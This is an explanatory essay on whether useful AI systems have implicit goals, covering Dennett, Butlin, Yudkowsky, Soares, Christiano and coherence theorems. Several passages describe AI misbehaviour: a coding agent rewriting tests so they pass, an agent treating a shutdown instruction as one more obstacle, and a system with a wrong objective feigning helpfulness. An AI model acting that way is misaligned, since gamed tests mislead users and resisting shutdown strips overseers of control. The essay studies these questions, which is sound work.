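# Implicit goals in AI systems built to do useful work

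## What is an implicit goal?

An implicit goal is a goal that no designer wrote down as an objective but that an AI system has anyway, because of its design, its training or how it interprets a request. A goal here means an outcome that a system adjusts its behaviour to bring about as circumstances change. People who build AI systems mostly want them to do work, such as answering questions, writing code, planning routes or translating. It is an open question whether a system can do that work well without goals and, if it cannot, whose goals they would be. The answers matter because a system that pursues an outcome nobody chose may continue when its users want it to stop.

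Most of the current argument concerns language models. Developers make one by training a neural network on an enormous body of text, adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts each next word well. They then refine it, partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs and a numerical reward strengthens whatever led to the good ones. The reward may come from human judgements or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers turn such a model into an agent by adding a scaffold, which is ordinary software that calls the model repeatedly, gives it memory and tools such as a web browser, and carries out its outputs. Although the model itself only produces text, the agent can spend hours changing files on a computer.

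An agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions itself, usually over many steps. A tool computes and displays information but leaves the choice of action to a person, as a route planner does when it draws three routes on a map. A well-known 2012 proposal would have limited advanced AI to tools. An oracle acts on the world only by answering questions. The same language model can serve in any of these roles, depending on the software around it, so we cannot tell whether a system has goals just from whether it is called an agent, a tool or an oracle.

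An implicit goal is one that no programmer wrote into the system's code and no user stated in a prompt, the text that the model receives. A chess program's goal is explicit, for example, because programmers define in the code what counts as a win. But suppose a user asks an agent to fix a program, and the agent rewrites the program's tests so that they pass. Nobody asked the agent to make the tests pass by any means, yet that goal explains what it did. Goals that come from training rewards are harder to classify, because a designer did write the reward down. But the designer wrote it as a signal for adjusting the network's weights, and the finished network may pursue something that merely accompanied high reward in training, which would still be an implicit goal.

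### Four cases

A thermostat compares a temperature reading with a setting and switches a boiler on or off. It holds a room at 20 degrees through cold nights and open windows, but a candle under the sensor will keep the boiler off and let the room go cold.

A classic chess engine searches possible continuations and picks the move that scores best. Against almost any opponent, it steers the game towards checkmate. If somebody swaps two pieces between moves, it computes the best move in the new position and does nothing to restore the old one.

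*The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes a robot that rolls forward, scans the scene with a camera and fires a laser at any patch whose blue value passes a threshold. An onlooker would say that it exists to rid the world of blue things. But when a grey projector displays a blue hologram, the robot shoots the hologram each time it returns and leaves the projector alone. With a colour-inverting lens over its camera, it shoots yellow objects and makes no attempt to remove the lens. Adding human-level intelligence in a side module doesn't change what it shoots, because the firing code doesn't use that module.

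The last example is a language-model agent that has access to a computer and is told to fix a program that crashes on empty input. The agent reads files, edits them, runs the tests, and tries something else if they fail.

### Goals as what predicts behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett introduced the predictive account in *Intentional Systems* (1971), using a chess-playing computer as his main example. In principle, an opponent could predict the computer's next move by tracing the electricity through its circuits or by following the program's instructions by hand. Dennett observed that the best machines were already too complex for either method, even for their own designers. The opponent's best hope was to work out the most rational move, given the aim of checkmate, the rules and the position, and expect the computer to make it. Dennett called this way of predicting the intentional stance.

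Ten years later, in *True Believers* (1981), he concluded that any system whose behaviour the stance predicts reliably and extensively really does have beliefs and desires, and that there is no further fact to look for. An obvious objection is that everything would then count as having them, even a lectern, which behaves exactly as it would if it wanted to stay where it is. Dennett answered that attributing this desire to the lectern gives us no new predictions, because we already knew it would stay put and chose the desire to match.

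Robert Nozick, another philosopher, raised a harder objection. Martians who could compute the path of every particle in a human body would not need the intentional stance, so goals seem to exist only for observers of limited intellect. Dennett replied that the Martians would miss something real. A stockbroker can order 500 shares with indefinitely many different finger movements and turns of phrase, and the market responds to all of them in the same way. Martians who tracked only the particles would not see what these actions have in common.

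For AI, the predictions that matter are about new situations. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah compares two programs that play noughts and crosses perfectly. One reads the rules and searches for the best move, and the other looks up each position in a giant table. If the rules change so that three in a row loses, the searching program still plays perfectly, but the table program loses to almost anyone. This suggests that only the searching program was trying to win.

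By that standard, the blue-minimising robot does not have the goal of minimising blue. If it did, it would attack the projector, and it doesn't. The chess engine meets the standard only within the game, which suggests that its goal is narrower than winning, namely to get the best result that legal moves allow from the position it is given.

Dennett was willing to attribute a few rudimentary beliefs and desires to a thermostat. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* gives a reason to hesitate. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sensory inputs, and no single chemical explanation covers just those behaviours. Saying that the animal wants food therefore groups together behaviours that the chemistry does not. One simple mechanism already explains everything a thermostat does, so describing it as having a goal adds no further unity.

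The coding agent fares best of the four. A colleague can expect it to find the faulty function, change it and rerun the tests, without knowing which commands it will type. This prediction is less reliable than it would be for a person, because a language model may respond inconsistently to different users or prompts. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) cites this worry and treats whether stable states of this kind exist as largely an empirical question.

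It can also be unclear which goal to ascribe to a system. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask how an observer could distinguish the goal of winning a tennis match from that of winning it by a certain margin, or a mouse's pursuit of this piece of cheese from its pursuit of any cheese. They conclude that goal-directedness, the degree to which pursuit of a goal explains behaviour, cannot be an objective measure and only reflects how well a formal model fits a system. The problem matters for the coding agent because "make the program work" and "make the tests pass" usually predict the same actions, but predict different ones when a test is faulty. Formal measures of goal-directedness are meant to use such differences. Rajcic and Søgaard make a good case that observation will never single out one exact description, but this does not mean that all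 descriptions predict equally well.

### Goals as internal states

Other philosophers, including Jerry Fodor and Ned Block, have held that a goal requires an internal state that represents the outcome and guides action towards it. Commenting on Alexander's essay, Wei Dai imagined a variant of the blue-minimising robot that behaves identically but models the world as a grid of coloured cells and predicts that any blue cell it shoots will change colour. It also has a utility function (a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for preferred ones) that penalises blue cells. On the representational account, Dai's robot has a goal and Alexander's doesn't, even though an observer couldn't tell them apart by their behaviour.

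The goal of Dai's robot is still unclear. The real world is not a grid of coloured cells, and another commenter noted that the robot could satisfy its utility function equally well by altering its camera so that less blue reached the grid.

The chess engine clearly qualifies, since it represents future positions and chooses moves by their scores, but the thermostat barely does. Dennett pointed out that the same device could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were attached to other equipment, so its setting concerns temperature only because of what it is wired to. He thought that representation comes in degrees. As the device gains more ways to sense the cold and respond to it, there are fewer other jobs it could do. He considered it beyond doubt that goals describe a real pattern in behaviour, and plausible but unproven that a matching pattern exists inside the head.

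In neural networks, the second claim can be tested by experiment. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) proposes intervening on a system to test whether it has a mechanism that stores a goal or only appears to have a goal. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026), Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues intervened in this way on language models that write code. They required a goal to be present before the action, to allow different means in different settings, and to last as long as the action does. Their main test used 253 specifications, each listing two to four small jobs to program in order, such as checking a list of words for palindromes. They halted the model just before it began a job and recorded the output of 122 attention heads, the components that fetch information from earlier in the text.

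That recording was injected into a separate run of the same model, which was asked what operation was under way. The answer correctly described the coming job over 90 per cent of the time when the recording came from three tokens (words or fragments of words) before the job's code began. Transplanting the recording into an unfinished program in another programming language made the model carry out the same job there, in different code, in about 87 per cent of cases. These figures are generous because another language model judged the matches and gave credit for partial ones.

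The state lasted through the job, which is puzzling because this kind of network cannot carry an internal state forward over a long stretch of text. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model repeatedly rereads the task description, compares it with the progress visible so far and pursues what remains. When they changed what the heads read from the description halfway through a job, the model switched to a different job. A coding agent that works this way represents its goal, but it keeps rebuilding the representation from the user's words. The main experiment therefore provides evidence about goals that a user has spelled out, but little about implicit ones. Models of this size also did not reliably stick to a job when the researchers planted obstacles.

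### Goals as products of training

On the historical account, a system's goals depend on how it came to behave as it does. Biologists say that the heart's function is to pump blood because natural selection preserved hearts for pumping. But the heart has no goals, so a history of selection cannot be enough to give a system goals. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, the philosopher Patrick Butlin (2022) looks for what else is needed in the difference between two ways of training a machine.

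In supervised learning the trainer supplies the correct output for every input. AlexNet, an image classifier of 2012, learned to label pictures in this way. Its answer to one picture had no effect on which picture came next, and its training took no account of sequences. In reinforcement learning the system's action helps to determine the situation it faces next, and the feedback is a reward with no correct answer attached. Butlin's example is a program that learned to play Atari video games. It keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s, and after each step it moves the estimate in the direction of

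R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

which is the reward just received, plus the discounted estimate for the best action in the new situation, minus the old estimate. Credit for a late reward thus travels back along the actions that led to it. The program ends up taking steps that earn nothing at the time because of where they lead, and Butlin argues that a system has goals only if a learning process sensitive to such relations shaped it.

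The thermostat and the blue-minimising robot never learned anything, so on this view they have functions but not goals. Butlin also excludes planners that search a model their programmers supplied, such as the classic chess engine, but a chess engine that learned by playing against itself for reward would qualify. A language model trained only to predict text does not qualify, because its outputs never affected its later inputs during that training. Butlin mentions reinforcement learning as a later refinement and leaves open whether it changes this conclusion, but by his criteria a coding agent whose developers rewarded it over long sequences of actions has goals.

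Butlin's most contentious verdict is that a network trained by supervised learning to copy a reinforcement learner move for move is not an agent, although it does everything the original does. He accepts this, and argues that accounts based only on what happens inside a system at the moment of action struggle to separate AlexNet from the Atari player. The distinction offers little reassurance to someone who has to work alongside the copy. The historical account is more useful for saying where to expect goals than for predicting what a finished system will do.

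### Whose goals are they?

A sceptic can accept every observation so far and still deny that any of these machines has a goal. Alexander argues that destroying blue-uniformed enemies was the aim of whoever commissioned his robot, and that this aim was lost when it was translated into code. A blog post from a research project at Utrecht University, *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), makes the same argument about all existing AI. It argues that because people define the space of possibilities and the method of searching it, a chess program has no goals, but "we have". The post replies to the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, who had argued that even a chess program, given enough power, would seize resources to win. According to the post, this is impossible by definition because the program's goal means nothing outside the game.

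This seems right for the chess engine, and it explains the indifference to swapped pieces. But the post concedes that if people give a program possible actions that reach beyond the board, they should expect it to find strategies there. A coding agent can do nearly anything one can do from a computer, so the argument doesn't rule out such strategies for agents.

More recent scepticism is about minds rather than search spaces. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that AI systems really have the forms of agency that people attribute to them. *Can AI systems have free will?* counters that if talk of agency is useful, and perhaps indispensable, for explaining a system, that is good evidence that the system is an agent. This argument will persuade only those who already accept Dennett's criterion, which the sceptic rejects. Many AI researchers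 avoid the dispute. For example, *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) describes systems as agents to the extent that they adapt their actions as if they had beliefs and goals. That description is enough for forecasting what a system will do, but it does not settle who should be held responsible for the result.

### Several questions in one

Whether a useful system must have goals therefore depends on which account of goals we use. The classic chess engine has a goal on the predictive and representational accounts but not on Butlin's. Dai's robot and Alexander's differ only on the representational account, and Butlin's mimic differs from its original only in its history.

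Different arguments about useful AI rely on different accounts of goals. The claim that long tasks full of surprises require goals is predictive, because a system that keeps succeeding through surprises is easiest to predict by the outcome it reaches. Theorems about rational choice are also predictive, since they describe how a pattern of choices looks from outside. Theorems about world models, which are internal representations that predict what follows from an action, are used to infer something inside the system from its performance. Plans to leave the goal with the user address the sceptic's question of who owns the goal, and these plans work only if the machine has no ranking of outcomes that it acts on by itself. The representational account matters most in explaining how a system's reading of a request gives it a goal, because the goal has to get from the words into whatever guides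 the action.

Arguments about how a system was trained give reasons to expect a goal, but somebody then has to confirm it by watching the system or looking inside it. Nearly all the evidence about deployed agents is behavioural. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives the reason to want internal evidence as well: a system with the wrong objective may look competent and helpful for as long as helpfulness serves that objective.

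## Why would useful work require goals?

Long before coding agents existed, some researchers argued that no system could do difficult intellectual work without pursuing some kind of goal. They gave two main reasons. First, good answers are so rare among all possible outputs that something must steer a system towards them. Second, long tasks take so many unexpected turns that nobody can plan every step in advance. Both arguments are informal and don't depend on the theorems about rational choice that people sometimes cite for the same conclusion.

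### Answers as narrow targets

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008) that even an AI that only answers questions needs goals "in order to decide how to think". He was replying to a proposal, common among people who worry about advanced AI, to build only this kind of machine, called an oracle, because it would seem to need no goals.

A message of 100 characters, using only the 26 letters and a space, can take about 10¹⁴³ forms, and almost all of them are gibberish. Yudkowsky argues that if a machine reliably prints one of the few that answer a hard question, something must have steered it to that answer. He calls this steering optimisation and measures its power by how small a target it can hit in a large space. He sees the steps before the answer as narrow targets too, because the machine has to choose which information to gather, what to extract from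 it and which methods to try, and a superintelligent one would also have had to improve its own code. He concludes that the machine needs the goal of answering questions, and that this goal gives rise to subgoals for each step.

*Dreams of Friendliness* also explains why the need for goals is easy to miss. It argues that people imagine an oracle by consulting how it feels to answer a question, and so they leave out much of what answering involves. When someone asks you the time and you say "7:30", you don't notice yourself wanting anything, but you wanted to answer, you learned as an infant to turn your head, and you once paid for an accurate watch.

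The watch also exposes a weakness in the argument. It hits a narrow target whenever somebody looks at it, yet it has no goals, because its makers did the selecting when they designed it. A calculator is an even clearer case. It multiplies two eight-digit numbers by following fixed rules for carrying digits, and it prints the one right answer out of roughly 10¹⁶ possible strings of digits. The rarity of good outputs therefore shows that selection happened somewhere, but the designer may have done all of it before the machine was switched on.

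Yudkowsky's point about deciding how to think is stronger, because a calculator never has to decide this. Nobody has a fixed procedure for answering an open scientific question, so a system that answers one must detect when an approach is failing and try another. This looks like pursuing an outcome, an answer that meets some standard, but it is still not a goal about the wider world. A program that searches for mathematical proofs changes its approach when it gets stuck, but its only options are steps in a proof, so it cannot choose to acquire more computers.

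Yudkowsky imagines a badly built oracle that fills the universe with tiny users who ask tiny, easy questions. An oracle would do this only if it cared how many questions get answered in the world as a whole. If it cared only about answering the present question correctly, it would gain nothing from extra users, although it might still gain from extra computing power. So the argument makes it likely that a system that answers open questions has some kind of goal, but it does not establish the goal's scope, and the danger depends largely on that scope.

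### Subtasks without subgoals

One critic of Yudkowsky's essay denied that an oracle needs goals even in this limited sense. Toasters toast and kettles boil water because they can't do anything else, and nobody had to make them by constraining a general problem-solver with a goal. A search engine is far more complex, but it is also a special-purpose system. The critic argued that such systems carry out subtasks but have no subgoals.

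The difference between a subtask and a subgoal shows when a step is blocked. A database fetching a record has the subtask of reading a disk. If someone unplugs the disk, the database returns an error and waits. A system with the subgoal of obtaining the record would look for a backup, or for a way to get the disk plugged in again. Ordinary software mostly behaves like the database, and it sits idle until somebody uses it.

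This reply shows that impressive output alone doesn't establish that a system has goals. It is less convincing as advice on how to build an oracle. The critic thought builders could easily make a system without agency by not adding any. That was a fair description of software that engineers write line by line, but developers train language models, and training may produce methods that nobody chose to include.

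A system without goals could also do harm. In the forum discussion *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, one participant observes that a superintelligent calculator would answer harder questions without starting to care about anything its makers hadn't programmed it to care about. The discussion also describes an imagined tool that tells its user that a disease will not go away, and the user then commits suicide. If the builders had rewarded answers that were technically correct and easy to find, a self-fulfilling prediction would score well. That careless standard for answers would be enough to cause the harm, even if the tool had no goal concerning the user.

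Yudkowsky considers a proposal to give an oracle, an AI built to answer questions, the goal of having no effect on the world except through its answers. One version assigns infinite negative utility to any other effect. But a computer's hard drive exerts a tiny gravitational pull on everything around it, so the oracle would incur the infinite penalty whatever it did and would have no reason to prefer one action to another. Yudkowsky accepts that somebody could build an oracle, but he objects that "no effects except by answering" is as hard to define for a machine as the human values that the proposal was meant to avoid.

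### The danger in the plan

An oracle might have no troublesome goals and still produce a troublesome plan. In *What’s Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, the forum writer Raemon reconstructs a conversation with the alignment researcher John Wentworth, who imagines a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work. Wentworth argues that most of the plans that might work involve acquiring resources and power, because these help with almost any hard project. Most ways of acquiring power conflict with human values, and because those values are complicated, a search for effective plans is unlikely to find one that fits them by accident. Although the list itself has no goals, someone who asks an oracle for a plan that works will probably receive one of these troublesome plans.

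Raemon suggests that an optimistic researcher would read the plans and throw out the harmful ones. This assumes that the researcher can recognise harmful plans and that good plans are common enough to find. Wentworth expects good plans to be extremely rare.

A critic replied that the same reasoning would apply to beating a grandmaster at chess, which existing programs already do safely. The critic thought the argument probably failed for proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, but was willing to accept it for taking over the galaxy. Curing cancer and founding a billion-dollar company lie somewhere between those two tasks, and the argument does not establish whether it holds for them. Humans may need a great deal of agency to cure cancer only because evolution shaped them for other things and left them poor at abstract thought.

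One commenter tried to apply the argument even to chess. Suppose an oracle looks for the plan most likely to win, and anything can count as a plan. It might advise its user to ask the grandmaster how his trip to Madrid went. The grandmaster would realise that the user knew about his affair and lose on purpose. The critic agreed that such a system would win more reliably, but a program can play superbly without searching for plans this broadly, so training for excellent chess gives little reason to expect a system that does.

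Others proposed that the danger grows as a task becomes harder and more entangled with the real world. This is plausible, and it explains why chess and pure mathematics seem safer than running a company. But nobody in the discussion could say how much difficulty or entanglement is too much, which is what we most need to know for useful work.

### Plans that nobody can write in advance

Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, offered an argument that applies specifically to real-world tasks in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense* (2023). He says that an AI wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. We wouldn't say that a blender wants to blend apples, but we might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. Soares makes no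 claim about what goes on inside the machine, so his definition belongs with Dennett's predictive account of goals.

A long-horizon task takes many dependent steps, with surprises that force changes of plan. Soares claims that success at such tasks and wanting, in his sense, are more or less the same fact. He argues that any long plan will meet obstacles, because the world is large and nobody can observe all of it. A system that drifted towards a new target at each obstacle would rarely reach its original one, so reliable success requires a system that keeps returning to the same target. Soares holds that this comes in degrees, and that an AI that mastered long tasks without wanting to a greater degree would be a contradiction "or at least an extreme surprise".

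Soares was answering people who said that language models had turned out not to want much, and that those who had predicted goal-seeking agents should admit their mistake. He replied that the models of 2023 were also poor at long projects. A reviewer of his post noted that the same observation can relieve someone who fears AI, because models don't pursue long-term aims by themselves, and disappoint an investor, because no model can found and run a company.

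Why can't a system, or a person, just write out a complete plan and follow it? Soares addressed this in a comment about biological research. Suppose that a project needs ten experiments, one after another, and that each has four possible results. The number of possible histories is

4¹⁰ = 1,048,576.

A complete plan would need an entry for every situation in which the researchers might have to choose their next experiment. There is one at the start, then 4, then 16 and so on up to 4⁹, for a total of 349,525. Only ten entries would be used. Writing the rest would be wasted effort, and much of it would be hard, because a surprising result may force researchers to rethink their concepts before they can decide what to do next. Including something in the plan that interprets each result as it arrives would take far less work. Soares describes a reasoner as a way of compressing a plan.

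Soares concludes that an oracle asked for a full plan can respond in only a few ways. It can fail to find a plan, or run out of memory and time. It can supply a plan that includes a reasoner to be run as events unfold, in which case the goals that matter are the reasoner's. Or it can have its users report each development and give them one action at a time, though they may not be able to understand the actions. Soares says that calling this last system an "oracle" is falsely comforting, since it is steering events through its users.

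The arithmetic is correct, and it shows that a workable plan must contain something that computes the next step from what has happened so far. But that component might be a simple rule with no goal behind it. If the right response depends only on the latest result, four lines of instructions cover all 1,048,576 histories. A thermostat likewise handles endless sequences of temperatures with a single rule.

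In *dxu's shortform*, the forum writer dxu gives a more exact condition, that a system will represent a goal when the outcome is simpler to describe than the steps that lead to it. In noughts and crosses, a few rules of thumb are enough for perfect play without looking ahead. In chess, one sentence can define checkmate, but no short list of rules picks out the moves that force it. As a task gets longer, the possible sequences of steps multiply, but the outcome may stay as easy to describe.

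dxu expects capable systems to mix the two, using rules of thumb to judge intermediate positions and search to reach the good ones, and counts this mixture as goal-directed. Exactly where rules of thumb stop being good enough is an open question. It might be later than we think. In a discussion of whether an oracle could write a manual for beating strong chess players, one participant expected that a good coach could write instructions for beating an amateur at least once, but doubted that any existed for beating the world champion. Another pointed out that people have put enormous effort into playing chess well and much less into distilling it, so nobody knows how good the best possible manual would be. The same is true of research and engineering.

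### Two senses of "want"

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop the training of AI systems on human preferences, raised the best-known objections to Soares in the comments on the post. A system might be good at answering the question "Which action would produce the most X?" Its user follows the advice, runs into an obstacle, describes it and asks again. Together, the user and the system can keep making progress toward X however many surprises they meet. But the same system could give equally good advice about Y, because its skill is in predicting the results of actions, and it may want neither X nor Y.

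Christiano's second objection is that users can change a model's target by changing the prompt. Language models already meet Soares's definition, because they suggest new routes when an obstacle blocks the old one. But people who argue that AI systems will resist their makers assume that the makers can't control what a system pursues and can't test it properly. A model that pursues whatever its prompt specifies does not fit that assumption.

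Christiano accused Soares of switching between two meanings of "want". In the weak sense, a system wants an outcome if it adapts to obstacles on the way to a target someone has given it. In the strong sense, it holds to a target of its own and will undermine tests and safety measures that stand in the way. Long tasks require wanting in the weak sense almost by definition. But the conclusion that such systems are dangerous depends on the strong sense, and he saw no argument that long tasks require it.

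Christiano also wanted a prediction from Soares, whose example of a task beyond AI was writing a long series of novels with a lot of foreshadowing. Christiano suggested that a writer could decide what will happen and then plant hints of it, and he asked whether Soares thought it was hard to carry out these steps or to come up with the approach. He suspected that Soares would still be writing such posts after AI had made research and development ten times faster. He thought Soares should already have changed his mind somewhat as models became able to handle longer tasks.

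Christiano thought AI systems could come to want things, but he disagreed with Soares about the cause. He expected a system that earns high reward in many different settings to be especially likely to want reward, or something that reliably accompanied reward in training. On this view, the risk rises with general competence, and each newly trained model provides evidence about it.

Soares's defenders had two main answers. One agreed that a system that wants whatever its prompt tells it to want would be very safe, but said it would still want something. In this defender's view, Soares had claimed only that systems that succeed at long tasks want things, and whether people will be able to see and control what future systems want was a question for later. The other defender was responding to a commenter who claimed to be able to plan the destruction of the world without wanting it, with only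 the goal of answering Christiano's question. The defender replied that Soares accepted that a system can plan for X without wanting X, and that the question was whether it can do so without wanting anything at all. The defender argued that a person who answers Christiano's question probably does so because answering serves other goals, and that an AI that could answer sufficiently hard and varied questions would probably have other goals too.

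The first answer is right about what Soares wrote, but his claim is modest on that reading. The second relies on an analogy with people, who had goals long before they answered questions. Another participant replied that a system can explain how to solve problems without solving the ones that get in the way of its explanation. If the power fails halfway through an answer, for example, the system might just stop.

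A language model on its own may have no goal beyond responding to its input, but the same model keeps steering towards an outcome when a scaffold repeatedly asks it for the next step. One commenter, setting out Soares's side of the argument, observed that harder problems give developers a reason to let the whole system handle more of the obstacles. Competitive pressure gives them another. The model and scaffold together could become dangerous even if no one trained a network with its own goals.

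A further objection is that an AI could do useful long-term work while wanting only short-term things. Suppose an AI works on a six-month project. Every hour, a person rates its latest actions by how much they seem to help the project, and developers train it only on these ratings. The AI might come to want approval for the next hour's work and not care how the project turns out. Companies achieve long-term aims in a similar way, through employees who mainly want to satisfy their managers. A critic replied that the employees do want things, and that managers work hard to give them the right incentives. The objector accepted this but maintained that short-term wants are much less dangerous than long-term ones. It is unclear how much performance developers would lose by training this way. Human raters can only reward what looks useful to them, so they may penalise steps whose value shows up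 months later.

### Which goal would a system acquire?

Soares also claims, with what he says is even less argument, that the goal a system needs for long tasks does not have to be the one its developers trained it for or its users asked for. Natural selection favoured humans who left many descendants, but the humans it produced want good meals, warm nights and admiring friends, which used to go together with having descendants. The invention of birth control showed that they had never been aiming at reproduction as such. Soares expects an AI to end up likewise with "a tangled web of correlates" of the intended goal.

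He combines the two claims to warn that if a system is excellent at getting past obstacles and is aiming at the wrong thing, people who try to shut it down become one more obstacle. This step relies on the strong sense of "want", because a system whose target comes from its prompt has no obvious reason to protect that target from the person who writes the prompt. The reviewer of his post suggested another way to avoid this outcome. A system could want both to finish a long project and to act with integrity, as people often do, and integrity could prevail when the two conflict.

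The comparison with evolution is suggestive but only a single case. One commenter doubted that careful observers would have needed modern birth control to see the mismatch, since an Egyptian medical papyrus from about 1850 BCE contains contraceptive recipes. If the commenter is right, the comparison is a little more encouraging than Soares intended, because a careful observer could have spotted the wrong goal long before it had large effects.

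Yudkowsky and Soares make two claims in their book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The first is that training an AI to succeed at hard tasks will make it behave as though it wants things, because persistence is part of succeeding. The second is that it will not want what its makers intended. The philosopher William MacAskill objected in a review that evolution had no aim of producing creatures that would pursue reproduction in unfamiliar surroundings, whereas AI developers will be trying to make their systems' goals hold up in new situations. His objection applies only to the second claim, which it weakens to the extent that developers can tell whether they have succeeded.

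### What long-running agents can settle

A commenter on Soares's post asked for predictions that would distinguish his theory from others, and offered some. The commenter gave a 70 per cent chance that by December 2025 an AI would write novels that won at least half of blind comparisons with novels picked at random from an American bookshop. If that happened, the commenter was 85 per cent confident that a system about as tool-like as GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, could do it. Another participant objected that the whole disagreement was about the term "tool-like", which the forecast gave no way to measure. A third thought that researchers would need many more scientific insights before they could measure it.

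Coding agents have since become much better at sustained work. This matches Soares's prediction if "wanting" is meant in the weak sense, but it is not much of a test, because his definition almost guarantees that an agent that completes a long and surprising task will count as wanting to finish it.

Testing for the strong sense is difficult because developers changed their training methods over the same period. dxu observed that developers had moved from training models to imitate human text towards reinforcement learning on the models' own reasoning, and concluded that this removed almost all assurance of safety based on imitation. Others thought this conclusion was too strong, arguing that reinforcement learning which starts from human-like strategies may produce something very different from reinforcement learning alone, and that it might make a model more reliable without changing much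 inside it. If agents have become more stubborn as well as more capable, Soares can attribute the change to the long tasks and Christiano to the reward. To separate the two explanations, researchers could give two copies of one model the same amount of reward training, one on long tasks and the other on many short ones, and compare how far each goes to get past an obstacle.

The experiments by Sen Sharma and colleagues on code-writing models fit either view. Christiano would expect a promptable system to switch tasks when it interprets the task description differently, as those models did. Soares would expect models to want very little if obstacles could throw them off course. The two views would differ on an agent that can persist through weeks of setbacks and is then told to stop. Christiano's argument allows that it may simply drop the task, while Soares's warning implies that it may treat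 the instruction as another setback.

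## What do the theorems on choice, world models and power prove?

Soares argued informally that long tasks require wanting, but researchers also cite theorems to support the claim that capable systems have goals. Some of these theorems are about rational choice and connect consistent preferences with maximising a utility function. A 2025 theorem derives a model of the world from success at many tasks, and another group of results concerns agents that keep their options open. Researchers disagree about how much these results assume about goals at the start, though the proofs are not in serious doubt.

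### Consistent choice

In decision theory, a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences among lotteries fit a utility function if and only if they meet four conditions. X ≽ Y means the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and X ≻ Y means it strictly prefers X.

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X.
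- Transitivity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
- Independence: if X ≻ Y, then mixing each with the same third lottery in the same proportion preserves the order, so pX + (1−p)Z ≻ pY + (1−p)Z whenever 0 < p < 1.
- Continuity: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and some other mixture of them is worse than Y.

An agent that meets all four has a utility function u such that

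X ≽ Y exactly when E[u(X)] ≥ E[u(Y)],

where E[u(X)] is the average utility of X's outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose a program that books journeys prefers flights to trains and trains to buses. It is indifferent between a certain train ticket and a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of a flight and a 20 per cent chance of a bus. If we give the flight a utility of 1 and the bus a utility of 0, the train must have a utility of 0.8. We can then predict that the program will keep its train ticket when offered a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of a flight and a 40 per cent chance of a bus, which is worth only 0.6. These utilities summarise the program's choices, and the program need not store them.

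Now suppose the program's preferences run in a circle. It prefers a flight to a train, a train to a bus and a bus to a flight, and it will pay £1 for each swap to a ticket it prefers. If it starts with a bus ticket, it pays £1 to swap to a train ticket, £1 more for a flight and £1 more for a bus, so it ends up with a bus ticket again and £3 less. Philosophers call this a money pump, and after 100 rounds the program has lost £300.

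Many writers on AI safety generalise from such cases in what they call a coherence argument. They claim that an agent will sometimes throw away things it values unless it acts as though it were maximising expected utility. They reason that a highly capable AI would avoid such losses, so it would act like a maximiser. They then expect a maximiser to have goals, gather resources and resist being switched off.

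### A utility function for twitching

Rohin Shah objected in 2018 that the last step fails because any behaviour maximises some utility function. Katja Grace restates his objection in AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), using the example of a creature that just twitches.

It is easy to construct such a function. Suppose a robot's arm moves left or right every second according to a random number generator. Let rₜ be the number generated at second t, either 0 or 1, and let mₜ be the movement, with 0 for left and 1 for right. For each complete history h of numbers and movements, define

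U(h) = 1 if mₜ = rₜ at every second, and U(h) = 0 otherwise.

The robot always scores 1, the highest possible utility. If the first three numbers are 0, 1 and 1, it can still score 1 after the sequence left, right, right, but not after any of the other seven. We can define a utility function like this for any other system by giving a utility of 1 to the histories in which it acts as it actually would.

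The robot is therefore a perfect maximiser, but it has no goal in any useful sense. If its battery runs low, it will not look for a charger. A system that tried to twitch as many times as possible might well look for one, so we would predict different behaviour from the two. Like the desire attributed to Dennett's lectern, U doesn't help us predict anything new, because we built it from the robot's behaviour.

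The objection also applies to the money pump. Grace gives the example of a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The traveller ends up back where they started with less money, as in a money pump, but may simply have wanted to visit Paris. The booking program that ends up with its original bus ticket might likewise have trading tickets as a goal. We can call its trades a mistake only if we assume that its goal concerns the ticket and money it ends up with. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, an overview from AI Impacts, therefore concludes that coherence is consistent with any behaviour.

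In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez agrees that every object maximises some utility function, but argues that if it is useful for you to model something as a maximiser, its behaviour will seem goal-directed to you. This is plausible, because such a model usually helps only when the utility function is much simpler than the behaviour. But this is now Dennett's claim, and we have to observe a particular system to find out whether the model helps with it.

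A more substantial reply is that training an AI on how tasks turn out, as developers often do, should produce a system that acts as though it ranked outcomes. A strategy that wastes resources by going in circles scores worse than one that doesn't. Shah himself thinks people will probably build goal-directed agents. He denies only that a theorem about consistency shows this, and he is right, because the reply depends entirely on what developers reward.

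Competition might supply the missing premise instead. One critic of coherence arguments imagined teenagers in a pretend stock market who care only about making prices show funny numbers, and so ignore obvious opportunities for profit. Someone replied that these teenagers would soon run out of money, leaving the market to traders who acted consistently. That is a fair point about markets, but it applies to AI only where systems that don't waste resources replace those that do.

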